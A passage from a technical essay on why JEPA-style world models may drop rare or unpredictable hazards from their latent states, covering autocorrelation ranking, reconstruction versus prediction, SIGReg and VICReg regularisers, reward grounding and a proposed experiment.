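The latent state may leave out the lorry despite its autocorrelation of 0.99, because other features may have higher ones. The weather, the type of road and a scratch on the lens all change more slowly. Features that never change within a recording rank highest. *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2025), which applies the same operator to JEPAs trained on time series, describes features with an eigenvalue of 1 as invariant in expectation.

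A single slow variable can also take up several places. In the Gaussian world, a variable with an autocorrelation of 0.999 has ten uncorrelated versions (linear, quadratic, cubic and so on) with eigenvalues above 0.99. All ten would rank ahead of the lorry. Klindt and colleagues observed a small case of this. When they gave the variables different speeds, the encoder learned a quadratic version of a slow variable instead of a faster variable.

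*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested JEPAs on videos of a moving dot against a noisy background. The JEPAs located the dot at least as well as a reconstruction model when the noise changed in every frame, but failed when it stayed the same throughout each video. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) explains why these objectives reward encoding such fixed noise. The noise differs between recordings, so it provides the variation the objective requires, and it is constant within each recording, so it is easy to predict.

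The problem still affects current models. *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) repeated the fixed-noise test with LeWorldModel on a simulated robot arm. A linear probe could recover the positions of the gripper and the cube from the latent state when there was no noise, but could recover neither when the noise was strong. The cube was part of the task and appeared routinely, so a rare hazard in the same recordings would have had little chance of being recoverable.

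### Reconstruction penalises rarity instead

A model that reconstructs images ranks features differently. If a hazard changes the image by s (the length of the vector of pixel differences), then leaving it out adds an average squared error of about

p(1 − p)s² ≈ ps².

This is the variance the hazard contributes to the image. It includes the factor p, so reconstruction penalises rarity, unlike latent prediction with unit-variance features.

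For example, a lorry that changes 1,000 pixels by one unit each has s² = 1,000. If it appears in one frame in 10,000, its variance is about 0.1. A single leaf pixel that flickers between 0 and 1 equally often has a variance of 0.25. A linear model with one spare latent dimension would therefore reconstruct the images better by storing the leaf pixel than the lorry. Deep networks compress images in more complicated ways, but the loss still weights the lorry by its frequency.

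Reconstruction, however, does not weight objects by when they appear. The lorry and the stone each appear in one frame in 10,000, so they would get the same weight if they covered the same number of pixels.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) tested the two objectives on artificial observations of 102 numbers. Two of the numbers formed a signal that moved with the agent's actions, and the other 100 were random noise, redrawn at every step, with about the same variance as the signal. The reconstruction model recovered the signal only when its latent state was almost as large as the observation. A model with a temporal objective recovered it with about a hundredth of the error, but lost nearly everything else. This objective was contrastive (the model had to pick the true next latent state out of several), so it differed slightly from the JEPA loss. Training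 on both objectives together recovered the signal at every latent size, and with 100 latent dimensions it reconstructed the observations nearly as well as reconstruction alone.

Latent prediction is the better choice here if the hazard is part of the predictable signal. If the hazard is one of the 100 random numbers, the temporal objective discards it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) reports the same result for a clearly visible feature that determined the reward but changed at random.

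### A learned target can lose the warning signs

The discussion so far has mostly covered using each feature to predict itself. A predictor can do better by using one feature to predict another, such as a warning to predict a hazard. But Kim notes that a JEPA preserves the information it needs to predict another latent state, and the encoder also determines what that state contains.

Suppose a warning appears at random for one frame and a one-frame hazard always follows in the next, with both features scaled to a variance of 1. If the encoder keeps both, the predictor can predict the hazard exactly but not the next warning, so their total error is about 1. Two ordinary features with autocorrelations of 0.95 have an error of 1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.1 each, or 0.2 together. Replacing the warning and the hazard with these two features therefore reduces the loss.

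If a model has to predict a fixed target, such as the next image or the output of a frozen encoder that represents the hazard, the hazard stays in the target whether or not the model's latent state contains the warning. Keeping the warning therefore reduces prediction error. With a learned target, the encoder can remove the hazard from the target, and dropping the warning then doesn't increase the error.

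This also makes the loss a poor check on whether the model keeps a hazard. A low prediction error may mean that the model predicts the hazard well, or that the hazard is missing from both the prediction and the target.

### Discarding unstable modes

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. An unstable mode is a direction in which small deviations grow unless a controller corrects them, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on its end. A deviation of 0.01 that grows by 25% per step reaches about 0.09 after 10 steps and 0.87 after 20.

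They first show that a controller with access only to the latent state can stabilise a linear system exactly when the encoder preserves every mode that doesn't die out by itself. If two situations differ only in a mode the encoder drops, the controller takes the same actions in both, so it can't correct the difference.

They then show that training doesn't guarantee this. Split the state of a linear system into an unstable part u and a stable part s:

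u′ = A_u u + Δ s + B_u · action

s′ = A_s s + B_s · action

The unstable part doesn't appear in the second equation, so an encoder that keeps only s can predict its next latent state exactly. The loss also includes SIGReg, a regulariser that pushes the latent states towards a standard Gaussian. If s is Gaussian, rescaling it satisfies SIGReg perfectly. Both parts of the loss are then at their minimum, and the latent state contains no information about the pole's tendency to fall.

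The result applies only to linear systems without noise, and only when the latent state has fewer dimensions than the true state. (With equally many dimensions, a linear encoder that dropped a direction couldn't satisfy SIGReg.) It shows only that, for some systems and datasets, an encoder that drops every unstable mode can reach the minimum. An encoder that keeps an unstable mode can also predict without error in such a system, so the prediction loss doesn't distinguish them. The ranking by autocorrelation doesn't distinguish them either, because it assumes stable statistics, which a growing deviation doesn't have.

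In their simplest experiment, Toso and colleagues trained a one-dimensional latent state on a system with one stable and one unstable mode. They made the starting deviations 30 times smaller along the unstable mode, to imitate data from an operator who avoids disasters. The model learned a direction far from the unstable one, and its controller failed. The data and the objective can therefore both contribute to losing the unstable direction.

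The experiments with images are less clear-cut. On CartPole, a simulated pole on a moving cart, a controller based on a linear approximation of the learned dynamics failed in all ten trials. A planner that sampled many action sequences succeeded in all ten with the same model. The encoder must therefore have kept enough information to balance the pole, even though the linear controller couldn't use it. (It also received the pole's angle and speed directly, alongside the images.)

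A sampling planner also failed on a simulated walking robot. It moved the robot less than a metre on average, compared with 14.4 metres when it used the true simulator. This is better evidence of a practical problem, although either a poor predictor or a poor encoder could have caused the failure.

Toso and colleagues address this by making the model reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. With this extra loss, the linear controller balanced the pole in every trial, and the robot walked 9.2 metres. They prove that, for linear systems, perfect reconstruction stops the encoder from discarding anything that the actions can change within the sequence. But many hazards, such as another driver's mistake, don't depend on the agent's actions.

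Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found an even simpler hazard that this approach misses. They trained a world model on latent prediction and action reconstruction in a maze where a ball could hit a block. The block was visible and stayed still throughout each episode, so ranking features by autocorrelation would put it near the top. Yet when they moved just the block, the latent state changed by only about 0.001% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes.

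This is probably because the listed loss has no variance term. Without one, storing a feature doesn't lower the loss just because the feature is easy to predict, and the ball's actions can't move the block. Whether slow features survive therefore depends on the regulariser as well as the prediction loss.

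## Experiments that separate predictability from importance

In ordinary recordings, a feature's predictability and its importance to the agent are hard to separate, so when an encoder drops a feature, either could be the reason. Pendharkar built small artificial worlds in which one can change while the other stays fixed.

### A visible feature that nobody can predict

The main world consists of grey images, 12 pixels by 12. A small patch in one corner is either on or off, and behind it a wave pattern moves in a completely predictable way. Each version of the world gives the patch two properties:

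- It is controllable if the agent's action switches it, and uncontrollable if it changes by itself.
- It is relevant if it determines the reward (the agent earns 1 when its action matches the patch and 0 otherwise), and irrelevant if it doesn't affect the reward.

Of the four combinations, the uncontrollable but relevant patch is most like a road hazard, because the agent can't influence it but has to react to it.

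For uncontrollable patches, another setting, q, is the probability that the patch keeps its value in the next frame. At q = 1 the patch stays constant, and at q = 0.5 it is equally likely to keep or change its value. Its autocorrelation is 2q − 1, which falls from 1 to 0 as q falls from 1 to 0.5. The relevant patch determines the reward at every q, so if an encoder keeps it at q = 1 and drops it at q = 0.5, it can't be dropping the patch because it is irrelevant.

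Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives. The first two were image reconstruction and plain latent prediction. Three more used the agent's actions but no reward: an action-conditioned JEPA, whose predictor receives the action, and two versions that learn to infer the action from the latent states. The sixth, a reward-grounded JEPA, also learned from reward labels. A supervised encoder trained on the patch's true value served as a reference.

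The main measure was the accuracy of a linear probe for the patch, where guessing gives 0.50. These are the results for the uncontrollable, relevant patch at q = 0.5, in the main world and in a second one that looks like a simple maze:

| Objective | Main world | Maze world |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.52 | 0.52 |
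| Inverse dynamics, random actions | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Supervised reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the main world, all four reward-free predictive objectives lost information about the patch. The estimated mutual information between the latent state and the patch, a measure of how much the state reveals about the patch, was zero for each objective. The latent states had not collapsed, since they still varied in about 40 effective dimensions. In the maze world, the two scores near 0.6 varied a lot between training runs.

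Reconstruction kept the patch in all four combinations, even when it was irrelevant. The reward-grounded JEPA kept it only when it was relevant.

Increasing the latent state from 16 to 1,024 dimensions raised plain JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. The moving background probably has enough predictable features to fill even 1,024 dimensions.

### Two results that complicate the explanation

If the action switches the patch, a predictor that receives the action can work out the patch's next value exactly, so unpredictability can't explain why the action-conditioned JEPA also scored 0.51 on controllable patches. The switched value is a nonlinear combination of the patch's current state and the action. *AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such combinations give training a weaker signal than features that simply persist, which may explain the score.

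Low scores alone are therefore weak evidence about predictability, and the effect of changing q is better evidence. In a third world with larger images, plain JEPA's accuracy was 1.00 at q = 1 and 0.61 at q = 0.5, while reconstruction's stayed at 1.00.

When the recorded actions were mostly correct instead of random, the inverse-dynamics objective kept the uncontrollable patch perfectly, because the actions then carried information about it. Recordings of careful drivers also carry information about hazards, since these drivers brake for them. Learning to infer actions might therefore preserve information about hazards that drivers react to, though not about those they fail to notice.

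### Unpredictable, but not rare

Pendharkar set out to show that this failure exists and did not try to measure how often it happens. The study used tiny images and didn't include a large pretrained model such as V-JEPA 2. It measured what the latent state contained but didn't test how well a planner would act on it.

The study's biggest limitation as evidence about rare catastrophes is that the patch was on half the time at every value of q. The encoder's 20,000 training transitions included about 10,000 with the patch on and 10,000 with it off, and it still lost the patch. A shortage of examples can't have caused that, so more recordings of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. But the study didn't test a hazard that is easy to predict and appears in one frame in 10,000.

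### Why rewards preserve the patch

Bisimulation is a way of deciding which situations a model may treat as the same. Two states are equivalent if they give the same rewards now and lead to equivalent futures. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give this version for an agent that follows a fixed policy:

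d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ W(P(s), P(s′)).

Here r(s) is the expected reward in state s, P(s) is the probability distribution over the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W is the distance between the two distributions, calculated using d.

Suppose two frames differ only in the patch, q = 0.5, and the agent always takes the same action. It earns 1 in one frame and 0 in the other, so the reward term is 1. The next patch value is a coin toss in both cases, so the two futures have the same distribution and the second term is 0. The total distance of 1 therefore comes entirely from the reward term, which has no equivalent in a reward-free predictive objective.

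*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds bisimulation to a JEPA world model but deliberately omits the reward term. The goal was to remove irrelevant backgrounds and distractors, and the method did make planning more robust to them. But without the reward term, the distance between the two patch frames is zero, so the method would encourage the encoder to merge them.

Rewards can also help preserve information about the situations that precede them. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a JEPA on images of zero to eight objects, where each action added or removed one object. Only one count earned a reward, but the latent states formed nine clusters, one per count, because each count leads to a different pattern of future rewards. An encoder trained on the reward alone formed only three rough groups. A penalty for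 crashing could similarly help a model keep information about warning signs several steps before a crash.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a deterministic environment, if the prediction and reward errors are zero for every observation, the encoder gives different latent states to any two observations that aren't equivalent. It is hard to check that the errors are zero for rare hazards. If a hazard carries a penalty of 1 and appears in one frame in 10,000, ignoring it adds only 0.0001 to the model's average squared reward error.

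### Whether reward labels reach rare events

Pendharkar also tested how many reward labels the method needs. The probe's accuracy was 0.72 with labels on 1% of transitions, 0.77 with 2% and 1.00 with 5%. Pendharkar counted the patch as kept if accuracy was above 0.75, so 2% was just enough.

That was 400 labels, about 200 for each patch value. If a hazard appears once in 10,000 transitions, labelling 2% of a million transitions would give 20,000 labels, only about two of them for the hazard. Getting 200 labelled hazards at that rate would take 100 million transitions.

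Developers don't have to choose labels at random, and an impact sensor could flag every crash. All 100 hazards in the million transitions would then have labels, but they would still make up a tiny part of the average loss. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) estimates this effect for a model that predicts both a patient's next state and a diagnosis. The diagnosis occurs in about 0.9% of weeks, and its label supplies at most about 1% of the squared-gradient scale available to the encoder. The limiting factor is h(1 − h), where h is the probability of the event. For a one-in-10,000 hazard, this factor is about 0.0001.

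Reward models can also learn to ignore rare rewards. *DreamSmooth* (2023) attributes this to the squared-error loss. A model that predicts a reward of 1 a step late is wrong at both steps, for a total squared error of 2, while a model that predicts no reward has an error of only 1. In Crafter, a game with 24 sources of sparse reward, the reward model missed most of them, even though the game was deterministic and fully observable.

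Bisimulation has a similar weakness. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that, with deterministic transitions, the average distance between two random states is proportional to their average difference in reward. That reward difference is 0.5 for the patch with a fixed action, but only about 0.0002 for a penalty of 1 in one state in 10,000. The metric still puts the hazard far from safe states, but only about one in 5,000 random training pairs contains both a hazard and a safe state.

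A larger penalty can compensate for this. A penalty of 1,000,000 would make the average difference 200, provided the developer doesn't rescale rewards to a fixed range. However, the metric also depends on the policy, so survivorship bias affects the rewards as well as the recordings. If the recorded drivers always brake in time, a dangerous situation earns almost the same reward as a safe one, and the distance between them shrinks.

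*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) proposes replacing the actual reward differences with differences between samples from a learned reward model. The randomness of these samples keeps the distances between states from collapsing to zero when rewards are sparse. But it also separates states that are equally safe, so the encoder doesn't learn from it which states are dangerous.

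Reward grounding is thus a well-supported remedy for common but unpredictable events. Whether it works for rare events depends on the number of labelled examples and the size of the penalty, and Pendharkar's experiment varied neither the event's frequency nor its penalty.

### Training on physical quantities

An auxiliary head is a small network that learns to predict a known quantity, such as an object's position, from the latent state. Its error also trains the encoder to keep that quantity, even if the prediction loss doesn't.

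Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a game in which the agent moves one ball while another bounces around by itself. The latent states contained the bouncing ball's position but very little about the agent's own ball, so planning almost always failed. An auxiliary head trained on the positions of both balls fixed this. The researchers also used such a head during planning to penalise predicted collisions. With five bouncing balls and the smaller of two training sets, the share of collision-free runs rose from 78% to 88%.

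In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained auxiliary heads on a robot's joint angles and the position and orientation of its gripper. Without these heads, probes could barely recover the gripper's orientation, even when the model also learned to infer actions. Qiao and colleagues relied on actions instead, and measured how well differences between predicted outcomes matched the real differences.

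| Study | Measure | Without the extra training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Planning success with one bouncing ball | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Planning success at pushing a block (Push-T) | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Yan and colleagues | Correlation between probed and true gripper orientation | at most 0.11 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Qiao and colleagues | Correlation between predicted and real differences in outcome | 0.35 | 0.53 |

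The improvements are large where the original model had lost something essential, but they don't extend to every quantity. Zhu and colleagues tested their object-position head on the simulated robot task that Yan and colleagues used, and the probe's correlation with gripper orientation stayed at about 0.10. A developer therefore has to know in advance which quantities matter. For example, a head trained on car positions might not preserve whether a lorry is lying on its side.

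None of these three studies tested rare events. The balls and the gripper were routine parts of their tasks, and the heads had training labels throughout. Zhu and colleagues show that pretrained vision models can produce such labels automatically, which would reduce the cost of labelling millions of frames, but only for objects those models detect.

### Combining reconstruction with prediction

Another option is to add a predictive loss to the reconstruction loss, which preserved the patch in every version of Pendharkar's world. In the artificial test with 100 random numbers, Scardecchia and Yang found that this combination reduced the error in predicting the next latent state by a factor of almost 50 compared with reconstruction alone.

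They also tested this on robot videos, using a decoder that receives an earlier frame as well as the latent state. Compared with standard reconstruction training, the combined method reduced errors in the predicted video by 15–24% in unfamiliar settings and at the end of long rollouts. But with an ordinary decoder, the highest weight on prediction raised the reconstruction error by 54%. This error is averaged over whole images, so we can't tell from it whether the model lost background texture or small, important objects.

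In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026) used a simple linear system to test a model that reconstructs the observation from its whole latent state but uses a learned gate to pass only the most predictable part to the predictor. The model matched or outperformed a JEPA at recovering the true signal. The part of the latent state that the gate leaves out could still encode a visible but unpredictable hazard, but a planner that used only the predicted part would miss it in rollouts.

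Neither study tested rare events. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) comes closer. Its JEPA forecasts more than 1,000 clinical events, many of them rare. Splitting the predicted state into separate factors improved the average score across all events. But the average combines events that differ in both frequency and predictability, so it can't show whether rarity or unpredictability caused a failure.

### The missing experiment

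None of these studies varies frequency and predictability independently. *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events* (2026) lowers the share of rare events from 20% to 6.7% while keeping the transitions between them deterministic. However, it doesn't test JEPA encoders, and typical catastrophes are far rarer than 6.7%.

Pendharkar's patch would need only a small change: it should start and end at random, like the lorry and the stone in the earlier calculation. For any chosen share of frames p and autocorrelation ρ, the chances of starting (a) and ending (b) are

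a = p(1 − ρ) and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ).

All of Pendharkar's uncontrollable patches have p = 0.5. Four combinations would already be informative:

| Share of frames, p | Autocorrelation, ρ | Average length | Episodes per million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 frames | 250,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 200 frames | 2,500 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 1 frame | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 100 frames | 1 |

The number of episodes changes with p and ρ, so the experiment should train on datasets of several sizes. Otherwise, an encoder might lose the rare, persistent patch only because it had a single example. Collecting 100 episodes of that patch takes 100 million frames, which is feasible with 12-by-12 images.

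The test also needs balanced data. If the patch is on in one frame in 10,000, a probe that always predicts "off" is 99.99% accurate. The experimenter should freeze the encoder, then train and test the probe on frames where the patch is on half the time. For the reward-grounded encoder, one set of runs should keep the penalty fixed, and another should increase it as the patch gets rarer so that the expected penalty stays the same. A third set could hide the patch from the camera, to represent hazards that the sensors never detect. The probe should then score 50% for every objective.

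If the spectral explanation is right, a JEPA's accuracy should depend mainly on ρ once it has enough episodes, while a reconstruction model's should depend mainly on p. The rare, persistent patch is the most important case. If a JEPA keeps it, low frequency alone doesn't cause erasure. If a JEPA loses it after training on hundreds of episodes, but keeps the common patch with the same autocorrelation, the prediction loss is probably not the cause, and the regulariser or the training process is more likely.

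## How anti-collapse regularisers treat outliers

The ranking of features by autocorrelation assumed a simple regulariser that only makes features uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. LeWorldModel uses a stricter one, SIGReg, which pushes the whole distribution of latent states towards a bell curve. A feature that is active only during a rare hazard has to take extreme values to reach a variance of 1, and a bell curve has almost no extreme values.

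### SIGReg step by step

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, introduced SIGReg, short for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation. They argue that a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction gives the lowest worst-case error when nobody knows in advance what the latent state will be used for. Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions is expensive, so SIGReg compares one-dimensional projections instead. Maes and colleagues apply it in LeWorldModel as follows:

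1. The encoder turns 128 frames, each from a different clip, into 128 latent states of 192 numbers each.
2. SIGReg draws 1,024 random directions. For each direction u, it computes the projection hₙ = u · zₙ of every latent state, which gives 128 ordinary numbers.
3. The Epps–Pulley test measures how far those 128 numbers are from a standard Gaussian.
4. The average of the 1,024 test results, multiplied by 0.1, is added to the prediction error.

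If the projections onto all directions are standard Gaussian, then so is the full distribution.

The Epps–Pulley test works with waves. For each frequency t, it computes the average

φ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t hₙ),

which for a standard Gaussian would be exp(−t²/2). The test result is the squared difference between the two, added up over frequencies with a weight w(t) that favours low ones:

T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt.

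Every term exp(i t hₙ) lies on a circle of radius 1, so moving one frame can change φ(t) by at most 2/N, no matter how far the frame moves. Balestriero and LeCun chose the test partly for this reason. Tests based on skewness and kurtosis raise each value to the third or fourth power, so a few extreme frames can destabilise training.

### Why a rare hazard fits badly

The earlier figure of 100 standard deviations comes from rescaling the on/off feature y to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 (an original calculation, not a published result):

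(y − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

If hazards appear in 1 in 10,000 frames (p = 0.0001), a binary hazard feature scaled to zero mean and unit variance is about −0.01 in safe frames and √((1 − p)/p) ≈ 100 in hazard frames. In a standard Gaussian, the highest 1 in 10,000 values start at about 3.7.

The encoder could still keep the hazard by placing its frames at the far end of a feature that otherwise represents something else, such as brightness. Those frames would lie about 4 standard deviations from the mean on average, and a threshold at 3.7 would pick them out. But they would supply only 0.16% of the feature's variance, compared with nearly all of it in the on/off version. The predictive objective rewards predictable variance, so with a strictly Gaussian target, the reward for keeping the overturned lorry again depends on how often it appears. That reward would be very small here, even though the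 lorry is highly predictable from one frame to the next.

### How strongly SIGReg pulls on a distant point

In practice, SIGReg doesn't enforce its target strictly. Yu, Hu and Xu (2026), in *QQWorld*, calculated how hard the Epps–Pulley test pulls on a point at distance h when the rest of the batch is near the centre. The pull is proportional to

h · exp(−h²/4).

It is strongest at h = 1.4 and then fades very quickly. They propose a replacement that sorts the N projected values and compares each with the value expected at that rank in a Gaussian sample:

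L = Σₙ (xₙ − qₙ)², where qₙ = Φ⁻¹((n − 0.5)/N).

Here xₙ is the nth smallest value and Φ⁻¹ converts a rank into a Gaussian value. The pull on a point is twice its distance from its target, so it grows the further out the point lies. For the largest of 128 values, the target is 2.66, which gives these pulls:

| Distance h | Epps–Pulley, h · exp(−h²/4) | Rank matching, 2(h − 2.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.7 |
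| 4 | 0.07 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | 6.7 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.7 |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 195 |

(The two losses have different scales and weights, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.)

SIGReg still pulls weakly on a distant hazard. The Epps–Pulley column understates this pull because its formula describes a single projection. A random direction in 192 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the hazard's direction, so a point 100 units out typically projects to about 7, and sometimes close to 0. *KerJEPA* (Zimmermann, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves that averaging over all directions makes SIGReg equivalent to a distance measure whose influence fades polynomially instead of exponentially. When the pull formula is averaged over directions in 192 dimensions (another original calculation), the pull is strongest at a distance of about 14, where typical latent states lie,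 and about 9% of that maximum remains at 100.

SIGReg is loose in other ways too. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) constructed batches of 256 latent states that used only 32 of their 64 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted 90% of these batches as Gaussian. Using more random directions didn't help, although larger batches did. They also found that duplicating one latent state in a batch of 256 raises SIGReg by only 0.8%. If an encoder gave a road with an overturned lorry the same latent state as the empty road, SIGReg would barely increase, even with both frames in the same batch.

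### Thinner tails and better planning

Yu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel with rank matching in place of the Epps–Pulley test and left everything else unchanged. To measure the tails, they calculated the share of latent states that lay farther from the centre than 90% of samples from a 192-dimensional Gaussian. This share was 31.5% in the original model and 12.3% with rank matching.

Planning also improved in all four test environments:

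| Environment | Original LeWorldModel | With rank matching |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigating through a door) | 84.3% | 93.7% |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| OGBench-Cube (moving a cube) | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Average | 79.75% | 85.08% |

The gains on Reacher and OGBench-Cube are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the evidence for rank matching comes mostly from the other two environments. In one of these, Two-Room, Maes and colleagues had suspected that simple, repetitive data made it hard for the embeddings to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian. Rank matching also depends on batch size. Average success was only 65% with batches of 32, but rose to 83.5% when each batch was ranked together with the previous two.

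However, a world model can plan well without a Gaussian latent space. DINO-WM, whose frozen encoder needs no anti-collapse regulariser, averaged 84.75% on the same four tasks.

### Noise or unusual events?

Yu and colleagues argue that heavy tails are harmful because extreme latent states push the predictor into regions it has learned little about, so errors grow over a rollout. But if the tails contain unusual events, thinning them might remove information that a safety-conscious planner needs. The paper doesn't examine which frames lie in the tails or measure whether rollouts that pass through them go wrong more often.

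Most of the tail can't be rare events, because it contains 31.5% of frames. The threshold is also only about 6% further from the centre than a typical latent state. Most of the frames that rank matching moved inwards must therefore have been ordinary. Linear probes for the agent's position and the block's position and angle in Push-T gave almost the same results before and after, so the better planning probably didn't come from encoding more about them.

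None of this shows what happened to the few most extreme frames. Rank matching would pull a hazard frame far towards the centre, but the frame could still be the furthest out in its batch, and a probe might still detect it. A good first check would be to sort the frames by distance from the centre and look at the furthest 0.01% under both losses.

Unusual frames may lie near the centre of the latent distribution rather than in its tails. Das and Chaudhari found that image encoders trained with SIGReg give ambiguous images shorter latent vectors, which puts them nearer the centre. These encoders learn to give similar latent states to different crops of the same image. When those states differ, shortening the vectors reduces the error. Using an encoder trained on everyday images with their own regulariser, Das and Chaudhari also detected galaxy photographs and chest X-rays by their short vectors.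 If world models behave the same way, the latent state of an unpredictable hazard would move towards the centre, and a search of the tails would miss it.

An encoder may also represent rare scenes in less detail. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes a score for how much a small change in an image changes its latent state. The score tends to be lower for images from sparse parts of the training distribution. Two accident scenes might therefore have more similar latent states than two ordinary traffic scenes that differ by as much.

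### The Gaussian uniqueness theorem

The recovery guarantee that Klindt and colleagues proved holds only for Gaussian variables. The uniqueness theorem behind this limit covers worlds whose variables are independent of each other, keep the same distribution over time, and change according to

z′ = m(z) + η,

where the noise η doesn't depend on z. If every best encoder in such a world recovers the variables linearly, the variables must be Gaussian.

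The reason is easiest to see for a single variable that changes continuously under constant noise. If its probability density is p, each eigenfunction φ of its dynamics satisfies

φ″ + (log p)′ φ′ = −cφ

for some positive constant c. Linear recovery requires φ(z) = z, so φ″ = 0 and φ′ = 1. That leaves (log p)′ = −cz, and therefore log p = −cz²/2 + constant, which is a Gaussian.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder will recover an on/off hazard, because such a hazard isn't Gaussian. A persistent on/off hazard also breaks the noise assumption, because it can only switch on when it is off and off when it is on. Neither violation proves that the encoder loses the hazard. The hazard has only two values, so any feature that separates them is a linear function of it. But an on/off feature conflicts with SIGReg because it can't match the Gaussian target.

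Continuous quantities, such as the distance to the car in front, fare better. Even if the distance isn't Gaussian, its leading eigenfunction always rises or always falls with it. An encoder that learned this eigenfunction might distort the scale of the distances but would preserve their order, so a planner could still set a threshold for "too close".

### Data from a goal-directed policy

When the simulated two-joint arm was recorded reaching for targets, its joint angles weren't Gaussian, and a linear function of the true angles never explained more than 50% of the variance in the latent state, compared with up to 95% for Gaussian angles. When the frames in each training pair were one, two or four steps apart, the linear fit was worse than always guessing the average.

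The reaching policy favoured certain positions, and the wrist angle clustered around two values. At the same autocorrelation, Gaussian data gave much better recovery, so a difference in speed can't explain the whole gap. To test planning, Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between pairs of latent states and converted them back into arm movements. The encoder trained on Gaussian data gave paths about as short as those planned with the true angles, while the encoder trained on the policy's data gave longer ones.

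Recordings of careful drivers also come from a goal-directed policy. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk. This is safe for a simulated arm but dangerous for a car on a public road, so driving simulators are the obvious place to collect such data.

### Regularisers that only control variance and covariance

VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularisation) makes weaker demands on the latent distribution. PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model that Maes and colleagues compare with their own, uses a version of it. For a feature with standard deviation s within the batch, the variance penalty is

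max(0, 1 − s).

A second penalty discourages correlations between features. Neither penalty restricts the shape of the distribution, so when both are computed over the whole dataset, a feature can be 100 standard deviations from its mean during a hazard without increasing either penalty.

Training uses small batches, though, which changes the result. With p = 1 in 10,000, only about one in 79 batches of 128 independent frames contains the hazard. In the other 78, the hazard feature is constant, so s is 0 and the penalty is the full 1. The encoder can lower the loss by replacing the hazard feature with one that varies in every batch. SIGReg has the same problem, since a constant feature isn't Gaussian either. Larger batches would help, but a batch would need about 30,000 frames to have a 95% chance of including the hazard.

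Klindt and colleagues compared VICReg and SIGReg on variables with different distributions. On Gaussian variables, both recovered more than 99.9% of the variance with up to 2,048 variables. When the true variables had heavier tails, recovery with VICReg broke down, while SIGReg kept working over a wider range. SIGReg, the stricter regulariser, may therefore be the safer choice for continuous quantities with occasional extremes, such as braking force. The comparison didn't include on/off variables.

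Developers can also change the target distribution. *VIScore* (2026) describes VISReg, which controls the distribution's centre, scale and shape with separate weights, so a developer could relax the shape requirement and still prevent collapse. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) includes a version of LeWorldModel with a sparse target, in which each feature is zero about half the time and occasionally large. This target suits a rare hazard somewhat better, because its highest 1 in 10,000 values start about 9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.7 for a Gaussian.

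## Predicting an average future instead of the possible futures

Even if the encoder keeps information about a hazard, the predictor can lose it. Most JEPA world models predict a single next latent state. When the present doesn't determine whether a crash will follow, the prediction that minimizes training loss is an average of the crash and the safe outcome, which can be almost identical to the safe outcome.

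### Why squared error leads to the mean

Suppose the encoder is fixed and the next latent state Z is random with mean μ. For any single prediction c, the expected loss is

E‖c − Z‖² = ‖c − μ‖² + E‖Z − μ‖².

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the best prediction is the mean, c = μ. In *VJEPA*, Huang (2026) describes training on squared error as equivalent to fitting the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance.

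Take a plan with a 1% chance of a crash, and let the safe and crashed latent states lie 10 units apart, at 0 and 10. The mean is

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

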